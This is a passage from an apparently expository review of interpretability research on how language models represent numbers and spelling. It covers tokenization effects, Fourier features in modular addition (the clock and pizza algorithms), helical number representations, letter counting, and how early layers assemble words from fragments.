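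The results for large models are consistent with this, since probes find all three digits in Llama 3 and mainly the first in Mistral and Gemma. However, each of these models uses the same tokenizer for input and output, so we can't tell from them whether input or output tokenization causes the difference.

### How often papers mention number tokens

If the output tokens change the task, an arithmetic comparison between Llama 3 and Qwen 2 partly compares two different tasks. Baeumel and colleagues checked how often researchers account for this. They searched 120 papers on mathematical or numerical reasoning, from four major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, for any mention of how the models split numbers.

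| What the paper does | Papers |
|---|---|
| Mentions how its models split numbers | 11 |
| Compares single-digit and multi-digit models without mentioning it | 83 |
| Tests only one kind of model, without mentioning it | 20 |
| Doesn't mention it and includes a model with an unknown tokenizer | 6 |

The 83 papers aren't necessarily wrong. Many problems in mathematical reasoning depend more on choosing the right steps than on adding large numbers, so the tokenizer may have little effect on them. Baeumel and colleagues say the effect could range from negligible to decisive. They selected papers by words in the title, so the survey may have missed some that discuss number tokens in more detail. Among the 11 papers that did mention number tokens, three compared models with different tokenizers and discussed what this meant for the comparison. None considered that the tokenizer also determines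 what a model has to produce in each pass.

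## Periodic patterns in number embeddings

Levy and Geva's probes placed the digits of a number on circles, and similar patterns appear in the embedding table. Some components of the embeddings of 0, 1, 2 and so on rise and fall every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. A Fourier transform detects such patterns by splitting the sequence of embeddings into waves and measuring the strength of each. A strong wave shows up as a peak in the spectrum, and researchers have often taken such peaks as a sign that a model has learned to work with remainders. The idea comes from studies of small models trained on a task that depends only on remainders.

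### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock, where the modulus is 12, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, with one token per number. The model trained on 30% of all pairs of numbers. It memorized these quickly but learned to answer the others only much later, a delay known as grokking.

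The trained model places each number on several circles. For a frequency $k$, let $w_k=2\pi k/113$. The embedding of $a$ contains $\cos(w_ka)$ and $\sin(w_ka)$, which give the position of $a$ on one circle. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two inputs using

$$\cos(w_k(a+b))=\cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)-\sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$$

and the matching formula for the sine, which amounts to adding the two angles. The logit of each possible answer $c$ is approximately

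$$\sum_k\alpha_k\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),$$

where the $\alpha_k$ are positive weights. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer.

The model needs several frequencies because a single frequency barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. With $k=42$, an answer that is 35 too high gets a cosine of 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer, because $42\times35$ is one more than a multiple of 113. With $k=14$, the same wrong answer gets −0.52. The cosines of the model's five frequencies explained 95% of the variance in its logits. Removing any one of them from the logits clearly worsened the predictions, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%.

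### The pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this method the clock algorithm and describe a second one. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. The other had constant attention weights, so its attention could add the vectors for the two numbers but not multiply them. Both placed numbers on circles, so the Fourier spectrum of the embeddings would not have distinguished them.

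The model with constant attention starts from the midpoint between the two numbers on a circle. Writing $w$ for $w_k$, the midpoint is

$$\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

It points in the direction of half the sum's angle, or in the opposite direction if the first factor is negative. The MLP then doubles the angle. It can do this without multiplying its inputs, because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. The two algorithms give answer $c$ the logits

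$$\text{clock: }\cos(w(a+b-c)),\qquad \text{pizza: }\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

On an ordinary clock face, each hour is 30 degrees. The table compares the algorithms on three sums, using one circle.

| Sum modulo 12 | Direction of midpoint | Length of midpoint | Clock logit of correct answer | Pizza logit of correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 = 5 | 75° | 0.97 | 1 | 0.97 |
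| 11 + 6 = 5 | 255° | 0.26 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | None | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Doubling 75° gives 150°, the position of 5. Doubling 255° gives 510°, which is also 150° after a full turn. Midpoints for the same answer therefore lie in two opposite slices of the circle, which gives the method its name. The method fails for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 because the numbers in each pair are opposite each other, so both midpoints are at the center. No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is 59, but some come close, and the model uses several circles to compensate. Its accuracy was 32.8% with only one circle left in its embeddings.

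The logits fit this account. After the researchers isolated one circle in the model with constant attention, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits and the clock formula 75%. They also measured how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference $a-b$, relative to its overall variation. This ratio was 0.17 for the model with constant attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention, as we would expect if only the first model's logit depends strongly on $a-b$.

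When Zhong and colleagues mixed constant and ordinary attention in different proportions, models changed from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm as the share of ordinary attention increased, and wider models changed at a higher share. But only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had circular embeddings. The rest used arrangements such as lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left largely unexplained.

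*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong's group had checked the angle-doubling step only by trying every input. It explains the step as numerical integration, in which the outputs of many neurons together approximate an integral.

### One algorithm or two

Later work disputes that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, grouped the neurons of each network by frequency and studied their inputs. In the first layer, a neuron's input is approximately

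$$\cos(wa+\phi_L)+\cos(wb+\phi_R).$$

If the phases $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are equal for every neuron in a group, the neurons receive only the sum of the two circle positions, as in the pizza algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each kind and found that the phases were usually equal or close, whether attention was constant or ordinary. Even the model that Zhong and colleagues had released as an example of the clock showed the pizza's pattern. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not occur naturally.

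This is good evidence that the two kinds of network begin in a similar way, but it doesn't show that they are identical. Small differences between their phases were statistically significant. One of Zhong's measures, which compares how the logits respond to changes in each input, still separated the two groups fairly well, although neither measure classified every network correctly.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both networks as using an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only even digit that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 is 8. In a pizza network with modulus 59, neurons of frequency 15 respond to numbers about four apart, because 59/15 is about 3.93. Groups of neurons with other spacings rule out most of those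 numbers until one answer remains. The two networks can therefore share a strategy but carry it out differently.

### Fourier features and helices in pretrained models

Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around to zero, so it is less obvious why a language model would represent numbers periodically. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on sums of two numbers up to 260, where every answer is a single token. They applied the unembedding to the output of each attention block and MLP, then took the Fourier transform of the logits across possible answers. The strongest high-frequency components had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. For example, on 15 + 93, one MLP raised the logits of all even numbers, while low-frequency components raised the logits of numbers near the correct answer, 108.

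To test whether the model depends on these waves, researchers removed either the fast ones, with periods up to about 10, or the slow ones. Accuracy was 99.7% before any removal.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without the slow waves from the MLPs, answers were often off by 10, 50 or 100, which left the last digit correct. Without the fast waves from attention, errors were smaller than 6. The model therefore uses slow waves to estimate the size of the answer and fast waves to determine the exact number, much like the two paths that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude.

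The useful embeddings come from pretraining. GPT-2 small reached 54% accuracy when Zhou and colleagues trained it on addition from scratch, but 100% in all five runs when they gave it frozen pretrained embeddings. This doesn't show that the periodic part of the embeddings was responsible, because pretrained embeddings also contain other information about numbers. Filtering out the periodic peaks before training would test whether it was.

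Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined the periodic and non-periodic parts in one formula. They studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of numbers up to 99, and modeled the hidden state for a number $a$ as

$$h_a\approx C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^\top,$$

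with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 and a fitted matrix $C$. A line combined with a circle makes a spiral, so they call this a helix. They chose the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10.

To test the helix formula, researchers patched the fitted state, instead of the real one, into a prompt with a different first number. In GPT-J, the real state raised the correct answer's logit by 8.34, the helix by 7.21 and a polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula doesn't succeed merely because it is flexible. However, the test measures the change in a single logit, which depends on how the unembedding is centered.

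At the "=" position, a helix for $a+b$ fits the hidden state well, and Kantamneni and Tegmark take this as evidence for the clock algorithm. But they could not find where the model multiplies sines and cosines. A model that added another way could also represent the result as a helix, because it represents numbers that way. The evidence for the helix is therefore stronger than the evidence for the clock algorithm. They also note that Gemma 2 must do more, since it has to combine its single-digit tokens first.

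### Peaks without readable remainders

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked what a Fourier peak shows about a model. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained system they examined, including transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, non-transformer models such as Mamba, and older word vectors such as GloVe. They found the same peaks in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text, with no model involved.

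People's preference for round numbers could explain this. If writers used only multiples of ten, the counts would jump at every tenth number, and their Fourier transform would have peaks at periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2. An embedding that reflected only how common each number is would have the same peaks.

For a controlled comparison, Fu and colleagues trained models with roughly 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. They used the Llama 3 tokenizer, which has a token for every number from 0 to 999. They then used a linear probe to predict each number's remainder from its embedding, and scored the probe with Cohen's kappa ($\kappa$), where 0% is chance level and 100% is perfect.

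| Source of the vectors | $\kappa$, remainder for 2 | $\kappa$, remainder for 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96% | 85% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 95% | 78% |
| LSTM | About 0% | About 0% |
| Number frequencies alone | About 0% | About 0% |

All four models had the peaks, including Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent network, and the LSTM, an older one. Recurrent networks read text in order and update a memory as they go. The transformer's score for 10 means the probe got the last digit right for about 87% of numbers. The LSTM had a stronger peak at period 10 than the transformer, but the probe could not find the last digit at all.

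The researchers trained the LSTM with the AdamW optimizer and this transformer with a newer one, Muon. The difference in optimizers can't explain the gap, because a transformer trained with AdamW still scored 72%. Adding residual connections to the LSTM, so that each layer adds its output to the previous vector as in a transformer, raised its scores to 85% for 2 and 39% for 10.

### Theorem 1 and a worked example

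Fu and colleagues explain the difference with a theorem. Suppose there are $N$ numbers, $T$ divides $N$, and $e(n)$ is the embedding of $n$. Let

$$F_\ell=N^{-1/2}\sum_{0\le n<N}\exp\left(-\frac{2\pi i\,\ell n}{T}\right)e(n),\qquad \Phi_T=\lVert F_1\rVert^2+\dots+\lVert F_{T-1}\rVert^2,$$

so that $\Phi_T$ is the total power of all waves that repeat every $T$ numbers. Theorem 1 has two parts:

1. If $\Phi_T=0$, no linear probe can classify the remainder for $T$ better than chance.
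2. For any $T\ge2$, any $C>0$ and any $\varepsilon>0$, there are embeddings with $\Phi_T>C$ for which no linear classifier has an accuracy above $1/T+\varepsilon$.

Some power at these periods is therefore necessary for a linear probe to succeed, but no amount of it guarantees success. The reason is the identity

$$\frac{\Phi_T}{N}=\frac1T\sum_{r=0}^{T-1}\lVert\mu_r-\mu\rVert^2,$$

where $\mu_r$ is the average embedding of numbers with remainder $r$ and $\mu$ is the overall average. The power measures how far apart the group averages are, but not how widely the members of each group are spread.

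The proof of the second part uses embeddings with a single entry. Write $n=r+mT$, so that for $T=10$ the number 347 has $r=7$ and $m=34$, and set

$$e(n)=Ar+Bm.$$

The table uses $A=5$ and two values of $B$.

| Number | $e(n)$ with $B=0.03$ | $e(n)$ with $B=31$ |
|---|---|---|
| 347 | 36.02 | 1,089 |
| 357 | 36.05 | 1,120 |
| 348 | 41.02 | 1,094 |

With the small $B$, numbers with the same last digit are close together. All numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 37.97, and those ending in 8 start at 40, so a linear classifier can separate the digits perfectly. With the large $B$, 347 is closer to 348 than to 357, and the best linear classifier gets only about 11% right. But $\Phi_{10}$ is 206,250 in both cases, because the term $Bm$ has the same average for every last digit and so cancels from $\mu_r-\mu$.

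The accuracy limit is easiest to derive if $B$ is above 45, because the embeddings of 0 to 999 are then in numerical order and their last digits run from 0 to 9 a hundred times. A linear classifier with ten classes can divide a line into at most ten intervals and predicts the same digit throughout each one. If a run from 0 to 9 falls within a single interval, exactly one of its ten predictions is correct. Each of the nine boundaries between intervals can add at most one more correct prediction, so the accuracy is at most $(100+9)/1000$, or 10.9%.

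We can also keep the two terms separate by using the embedding $(5r,\,31m)$. Apart from the constant component, its power spectrum is the same as that of $5r+31m$, because the two terms share no other frequencies. A linear probe can now read the last digit perfectly from the first entry, but the power spectrum alone can't distinguish the two embeddings.

The first part of the theorem is slightly too strong. For example, the numbers 0 to 5 could have embeddings −1, 1, −1, 1, 2 and −2. The embeddings of the even numbers and of the odd numbers both average zero, so $\Phi_2=0$, but classifying a number as odd if its embedding is positive and even otherwise is right for four of the six. The statement holds for logistic regression, the probe that Fu and colleagues use, because its best fit to such data ignores the embedding.

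In higher dimensions, a probe succeeds if the group averages differ along some direction in which each group has little spread. Fu and colleagues measure this with

$$\lambda=\max_v\frac{v^\top S_Bv}{v^\top S_Wv},$$

where $S_B$ describes the variation between the group averages and $S_W$ the variation within groups. For the last digit, $\lambda$ was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM than in the transformer. The LSTM's periodic signal was there, but variation among numbers with the same last digit obscured it.

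### What the text contributes

Fu and colleagues trained the same transformer on altered versions of the data to find out what lets a probe read remainders. The peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 looked almost the same in every version, but the probe's scores varied widely.

| Change | $\kappa$, remainder for 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4% |
| No more than eight numbers can interact | 77.2% |
| Context limited to 64 tokens | 72.0% |
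| Numbers can't interact with each other | 45.0% |
| Context limited to 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers replaced by sequences from other documents | 28.8% |
| Each number drawn at random, with the same frequencies | About 0% |

The last row shows that number frequencies are enough to produce the peaks. Remainders become readable only if the model also learns from the words around each number and from other numbers nearby. The model trained on the original text later learned six- and nine-digit addition faster than the model in the last row. Readable remainders may not be the reason, because the random draws also removed everything else the model could learn about numbers from the text.

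In eight pretrained models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, the scores for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 were all above 98%. The paper describes remainders for 3, 7 and 9 as mostly at chance, but the larger models scored well above chance for 3. Llama 3 8B scored 99.8% for 3 and about zero for 7, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 98.8% for 3 and 84.4% for 7.

Fu and colleagues also tested numbers up to 999,999, using the hidden state at the last token. The high scores for 10, 100 and 1,000 show less than they seem to, because Llama 3 splits a six-digit number into two groups of three digits. The last token already contains the last three digits, so the model doesn't need to carry over anything from the first token.

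### Why nine-digit addition is modular

Models can also learn periodic embeddings from arithmetic alone. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch only on addition, using two optimizers and two random seeds. One task used numbers of up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens. The other used only sums up to 999, so every number was a single token.

All the models trained on nine-digit addition had sharp peaks at the expected periods in their embedding spectra, and probes recovered the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. For models trained on three-digit addition, the spectra depended on the optimizer and the seed, and probe accuracy stayed near chance. With Muon, the peaks were at periods unrelated to these remainders. With AdamW, only one of the two models eventually learned to answer new sums.

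The difference follows from how addition works across tokens. Suppose the tokens of a number, from left to right, are $a_2,a_1,a_0$, so that its value is $1000^2a_2+1000a_1+a_0$. To add a second number with tokens $b_i$, we work from the right and carry $\gamma_i$, which is 0 or 1:

$$a_i+b_i+\gamma_i=c_i+1000\,\gamma_{i+1},\qquad 0\le c_i\le999,\quad \gamma_0=0.$$

The output token $c_i$ is what remains after removing the carry, so

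$$c_i=(a_i+b_i+\gamma_i)\bmod 1000.$$

In 412,847 + 231,431 = 644,278, the last tokens, 847 and 431, add up to 1,278. The model has to output 278 as the last token, just as it would for 147 + 131. A representation that recorded only size would place 1,278 far from 278, but on a circle with 1,000 steps they are the same point. These models have tied embeddings, so training on the output also gives the input embeddings this periodic structure. Since 1,000 is $2^3\times5^3$, periods of 2, 5 and 10 all divide the circle evenly.

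No sum in the three-digit task exceeds 999, so the examples fit ordinary addition, addition modulo 1,000 and addition modulo 1,111 equally well. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' earlier result that GPT-2 XL had no Fourier features after learning single-token addition from scratch. Nanda's model did learn periodic embeddings with one token per number, but its task was modular by definition. Single tokens therefore don't prevent periodic embeddings in general.

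The derivation assumes that the tokenizer groups digits from the right. Llama 3 groups them from the left, which makes no difference for six- or nine-digit numbers whose sum has the same length. But for 1,234 + 5,678, the last tokens of the two numbers are 4 and 8, and the last output token is their sum modulo 10. The general explanation still holds because this is also a modular sum whose modulus has the factors 2 and 5.

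The two tasks also differ in how many distinct examples they offer. There are only about 500,000 three-digit sums, and the models saw each one roughly a thousand times, so they could have memorized them. Fu and colleagues therefore compared two tokenizers on six-digit addition. The model learned the peaks and readable remainders with three-digit tokens, but neither when most numbers were single tokens. Six-digit addition removes the shortage of examples but adds another difference between the tokenizers, because a vocabulary of up to a million numbers leaves much less training for each one. As in Baeumel's experiments on output tokens, the tokenizer changed what the model had to compute.

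### Bases 15 and 16

If the periods come from the way we write numbers, changing the base should change them. Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition in three bases.

| Base | Remainders a probe could read |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2, 5 and 10 |
| 15 | 3, 5 and 15 |
| 16 | None |

They explain this with the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Addition modulo 10 splits into separate additions modulo 2 and modulo 5, and addition modulo 15 splits into additions modulo 3 and modulo 5. Since 16 is $2^4$, it isn't a product of smaller coprime numbers, so the model has no smaller independent problems to learn.

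The results for bases 10 and 15 strongly support the view that the base determines the periods. The explanation for base 16 is less convincing. The modulus 113 is prime and can't be split either, yet Nanda's model still used circles, at frequencies with no special meaning in our number system. The base-16 model also had peaks at seemingly arbitrary frequencies. It may have used them similarly, and a probe for remainders might not detect this. Removing those frequencies and measuring accuracy would show whether they matter.

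### What follows from a peak

By the identity above, a peak at period $T$ in any model means that numbers with different remainders modulo $T$ have different average embeddings. Before attributing the peak to learning about arithmetic, a researcher should compare it with the spectrum of the number frequencies in the training text. Some peaks are also built in by design, as in the number encoder in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), which uses sines and cosines whose periods are powers of ten.

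Whether the remainder is linearly readable requires a probe, preferably one tested on numbers it has not seen. The lack of a clear peak doesn't rule out a difference between the averages, because they coincide only if $\Phi_T$ is exactly zero. It doesn't rule out other kinds of structure either. Researchers studying multiplication modulo a prime had found power spread over all frequencies and concluded that models multiply by a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the choice of transform. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of some fixed number $g$, and

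$$g^x\cdot g^y=g^{x+y}.$$

Multiplication therefore becomes addition of exponents. Modulo 7 with $g=3$, the numbers 2 and 6 are $3^2$ and $3^3$, and their product is $3^5$, or 5. In the paper, the spectrum of a model trained on multiplication modulo 113 had only a few peaks when the numbers were ordered by exponent instead of size. As with the labels for Othello discs, changing the description revealed structure that was already in the model.

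A spectrum also can't show whether the model uses a pattern. The embedding spectrum of Nanda's modular addition model had six peaks, but later layers seemed to use only five. Zhong's pizza model had three extra circles that contributed little to its answers. Zhou's filtering experiments and the patching experiments with fitted helices are stronger evidence of use because they change the model's state.

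*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The model also represents months on a circle of twelve, which could mislead researchers into thinking it answers by moving halfway round the circle. It combines the two inputs at layer 18, where the researchers found waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. A circle of months for the answer appears only at layers 22 to 25.

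Patching confirmed this. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the state from the August question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14. Copying from 6 + 8 into a question about months made it answer February. They also trained probes for the periodic waves on addition alone. When they used these probes to change the sum in questions about months, weekdays and hours, the answers shifted as predicted. They had to make the waves ten times their normal strength, so the model probably relies on other information too.

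## The same text split into different tokens

Splitting a number into different tokens can change the steps a model needs to produce an answer. An ordinary word means the same thing however we split it, but the split affects how directly the tokens show its letters and how much work the model has to do to combine the tokens into the word.

### Counting letters in a single pass

Training can put a token's spelling into the vector that a language model looks up for that token. The lookup itself doesn't give the model the letters. If "apple" is one token, the model looks up one vector, and nothing in the lookup indicates that the word has two p's. This is the common explanation for why language models have often miscounted the letters in a word. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mentions one possible reason that models learn spelling anyway. GPT-2's tokenizer has a single token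 for "dictionary" but splits "dictionaries" into "diction" and "aries". The two words share no tokens, so a model can relate them more easily if it knows how its tokens are spelled.

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) looked for spelling information in twelve models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of six Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Each model completed 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and the correct answers were evenly divided among 1, 2 and 3. The answer had to be the next token, so the models couldn't spell the word out first.

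Most models did little better than the one-third accuracy expected from guessing. The base Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the three numbers. Instruction tuning changed these patterns but raised accuracy only to about 40%.

Linear probes did much better. For each letter, the researchers trained a probe to predict how often that letter occurs in a word, then tested the probe on words outside its training set. At the word's last token, the probes were right more than 80% of the time in most layers of every model, whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy exceeded 90% in the early layers when the probe had to count letters within a single token. It stayed below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

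These results are strong evidence that the models have some information about letters. Datta and colleagues also conclude that models often compute the correct answer internally, but the probes can't establish that. Suppose the hidden state at the end of "apple" has one entry for a p in second place and another for a p in third place. A linear probe can learn to add the two entries even if the model never does.

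The probe could also use word length, because words with three e's are longer on average than words with none. Keeping the training and test words separate prevents memorization, but the probe can still use length. The number of possible answers also varied by letter, because the researchers included only counts for which they could find 1,000 words. For a rare letter, the probe might only have to choose between 0 and 1, and guessing would be right half the time. We therefore can't compare the probes' average accuracy directly with the models' 33%.

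### Do the last layers suppress the right count?

To find where the models go wrong, Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens to about 100 prompts that each model had answered incorrectly. At each layer they measured

$$\Delta_p=P(\text{answer given})-P(\text{correct answer}).$$

The gap grew mainly in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer's attention heads added about 9 percentage points, its MLP 8, and the previous layer's MLP 4. In Llama 3.2 3B, nearly all of the increase came from the last MLP, which added 7.5 points. The researchers call these components negative circuits and argue that they suppress the correct answer.

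However, this gap can grow without any suppression. Suppose the correct answer is 2 and the model answers 1.

| | Probability of "1" | Probability of "2" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the last layer | 1% | 1% | 0 points |
| After the last layer | 50% | 30% | 20 points |

The last layer makes the correct answer thirty times as likely, yet the gap grows by 20 points. Some increase is inevitable in this test. The gap is near zero wherever the lens gives both numbers little probability, and it must be positive at the end because the researchers selected only cases where the model answered incorrectly.

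Qwen's bias toward "1" could also explain the result more simply. If the last layers raise the logit of "1" on every prompt, they will widen the gap between "1" and the correct answer when that answer is 2 or 3, without responding to the correct count. Applying the lens to words in which the letter occurs once would help separate the two explanations. On those words, components that suppress correct answers should lower the logit of "1", while a general bias would still raise it.

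Activation patching gave limited support for suppression. Datta and colleagues changed the word or the letter in the prompt and found no attention head that specialized in carrying letter information to the last position. Copying the output of one head in layer 32 from the clean prompt into the changed one made Qwen2.5-3B's performance worse by about 10–15%. They describe layer 32 as the final layer and treat this effect as confirmation of the lens result. But *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) lists 36 layers for the same model, so the head is not in the layer where the lens showed the largest change.

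A more direct test would replace the last MLP's output with its average and check whether the model counts more accurately. Datta and colleagues' main experiments don't include this test. Their evidence supports the claim that spelling information reaches the end of the word, but gives much weaker support for the claim that a finished count exists and later layers override it.

### Feeding a trained model a different split

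If the tokenizer makes letters hard to access, giving the model each letter as a separate token should help. Zheng and colleagues tried this with the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, without further training. They also tested other tasks where they expected a different split to help.

| Task | Standard split | Alternative split |
|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter in a word | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Finding words that form an acronym | 49.7% | 57.4% |
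| Choosing the correct description of some code | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers | 36.5% | 70.2% |

For the first three tasks, the alternative tokenization made each character its own token. For arithmetic, it grouped digits in threes from the right. Singh and Strouse had produced this grouping by adding commas, but Zheng and colleagues changed the tokens directly.

The improvement in letter counting suggests that part of the difficulty is extracting the letters from ordinary tokens. The improvement would be hard to explain if the model already had the correct count and only failed to output it. But the model still got more than a quarter of the answers wrong when every letter was a separate token, so there must be other causes. Single-character tokens also don't help with every spelling task. Zheng and colleagues tested three models on CUTE, a benchmark of spelling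 and character editing, and single-character tokens lowered every model's score, by 5.7 to 15.3 points.

The models kept much of their usual performance across 20 benchmarks, including CUTE. The table shows the average ratio of the score with the new split to the score with the standard split. The random splits always divided standard tokens into smaller ones.

| Instruction-tuned model | Random split | One character per token |
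|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These ratios overstate the models' robustness on multiple-choice questions, because a model can get some right by guessing. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options, OLMo 2's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 36.4% when the text was split into single characters. That is 43% of its original score, but guessing alone would have given 29%.

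When an instruction was split into single characters, models without instruction tuning (base models) wrote text full of errors, such as "I aam glade tio hear". Yet they could still recognize words split in unusual ways. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B could repeat a word from a nonstandard split 90.8% of the time, compared with 92.0% for the instruction-tuned version.

Both versions had trouble telling an unusual split from a spelling mistake. When asked to pick the misspelled word from a pair in which the other word was spelled correctly but split in a nonstandard way, they were right 48.2% and 55.8% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that base models continue the apparent misspellings, while instruction-tuned models have learned to reply fluently whatever the instruction looks like.

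This explanation fits another of their experiments, in which they fine-tuned a small Llama model on instructions and responses to find the source of the robustness. When a template separated the instructions from the responses, 78.6% of the words in the model's responses were common English words, compared with 7.0% without the template. A fluent response to a nonstandard split therefore doesn't show that the model's hidden states match those for the standard split. The states probably contain the right word, but also some indication that its spelling is unusual.

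### How early layers assemble words

Even standard splits often break words into fragments. If a tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", only the last fragment's position has access to all three. In interpretability research, detokenization means combining such fragments into a representation of the whole word.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether Llama 2 7B does this. They first compared 10,000 real words of two to four tokens with nonwords made by shuffling the same kinds of token. A classifier based on the most similar hidden states distinguished the two groups with 89% accuracy from the last token at layer 13. Its accuracy was only 61% from the second-to-last token, so the distinction depends largely on the model having received the whole word.

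Kaplan and colleagues then randomly split words that are normally single tokens, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they checked whether the input embedding closest to the last fragment's hidden state was that of the original word. This was true for more than 80% of words at layer 15, and for 93.2% at one or more layers. For words with typing errors instead of artificial splits, the closest embedding was that of the correctly spelled word in about 40% of cases at the best layer. They call this readout the logit lens, but they used the input embeddings instead of the unembedding because they were looking for the current word, not the next one. The choice matters in Llama 2, where the two are separate.

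Words that always have several tokens have no input embedding of their own to compare with. For these, the researchers used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into another prompt and uses the model's output to interpret it. They put the last fragment's state in place of X in the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word in 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, it failed to do so with states from any layer. The model may not have a unified representation of those words, or the repetition prompt may not retrieve it.

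In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to recover the current token and its neighbors from a hidden state. The probes worked well in the early layers at most positions, but at the last token of a multi-token word or name, their accuracy on the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply within a few layers. The model may be replacing the separate tokens with a representation of the whole word, for example replacing "n", "ort", "he" and "astern" with "northeastern".

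The researchers turned this drop into a score for finding the units that a model treats as words. If $\delta(t,i)$ is how much the probability of the correct token $i$ places from position $t$ falls between layers 1 and 9, the score for $n$ tokens from position $p$ to $q$ is

$$\psi=\frac{1}{1+2n}\left(\delta(q,0)+\sum_{t=p}^{q}\ \sum_{i\in\{-2,-1\}}s(t,i)\,\delta(t,i)\right).$$

The sign $s(t,i)$ is 1 if the neighboring token is in the sequence and −1 if it comes before the sequence, so a sequence scores highly if its last positions lose information about its own tokens but not about earlier ones. On Wikipedia text, 44.9% of the sequences that the method found in Llama 2 were multi-token words or names, compared with 5% in Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 has a vocabulary four times as large, and the sequences found in it included more phrases and pieces of code. The method missed most multi-token words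 in both models.

"Erasure" may be too strong a word, because Datta and colleagues could still recover letter counts at the last token of a word in most layers of several models, including Llama 3.1 8B. The hidden state probably keeps some information about spelling but stops representing the separate tokens in the form that Feucht and colleagues' probes had learned.

### Which components do the assembling

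The experiments so far detect assembled words but don't identify the model components that assemble them. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) found evidence of this assembly in a model's weights, without running the model on any text. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching instead. They split single-token words in two and, two layers from the end of the model, measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states of the last fragment and the unsplit word.

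They then paired a split that worked with one that failed. In Llama 2 7B, "po" and "or" produced a state close to that of "poor", with a similarity of 0.91, while "err" and "or" reached only 0.48 for "error". Both splits end in "or", so the difference must come from the first fragment. When they copied the output of the second layer's attention block from the "poor" run into the "error" run, the state moved towards "poor". Across 6,409 such pairs, this patch closed 53% of the gap.

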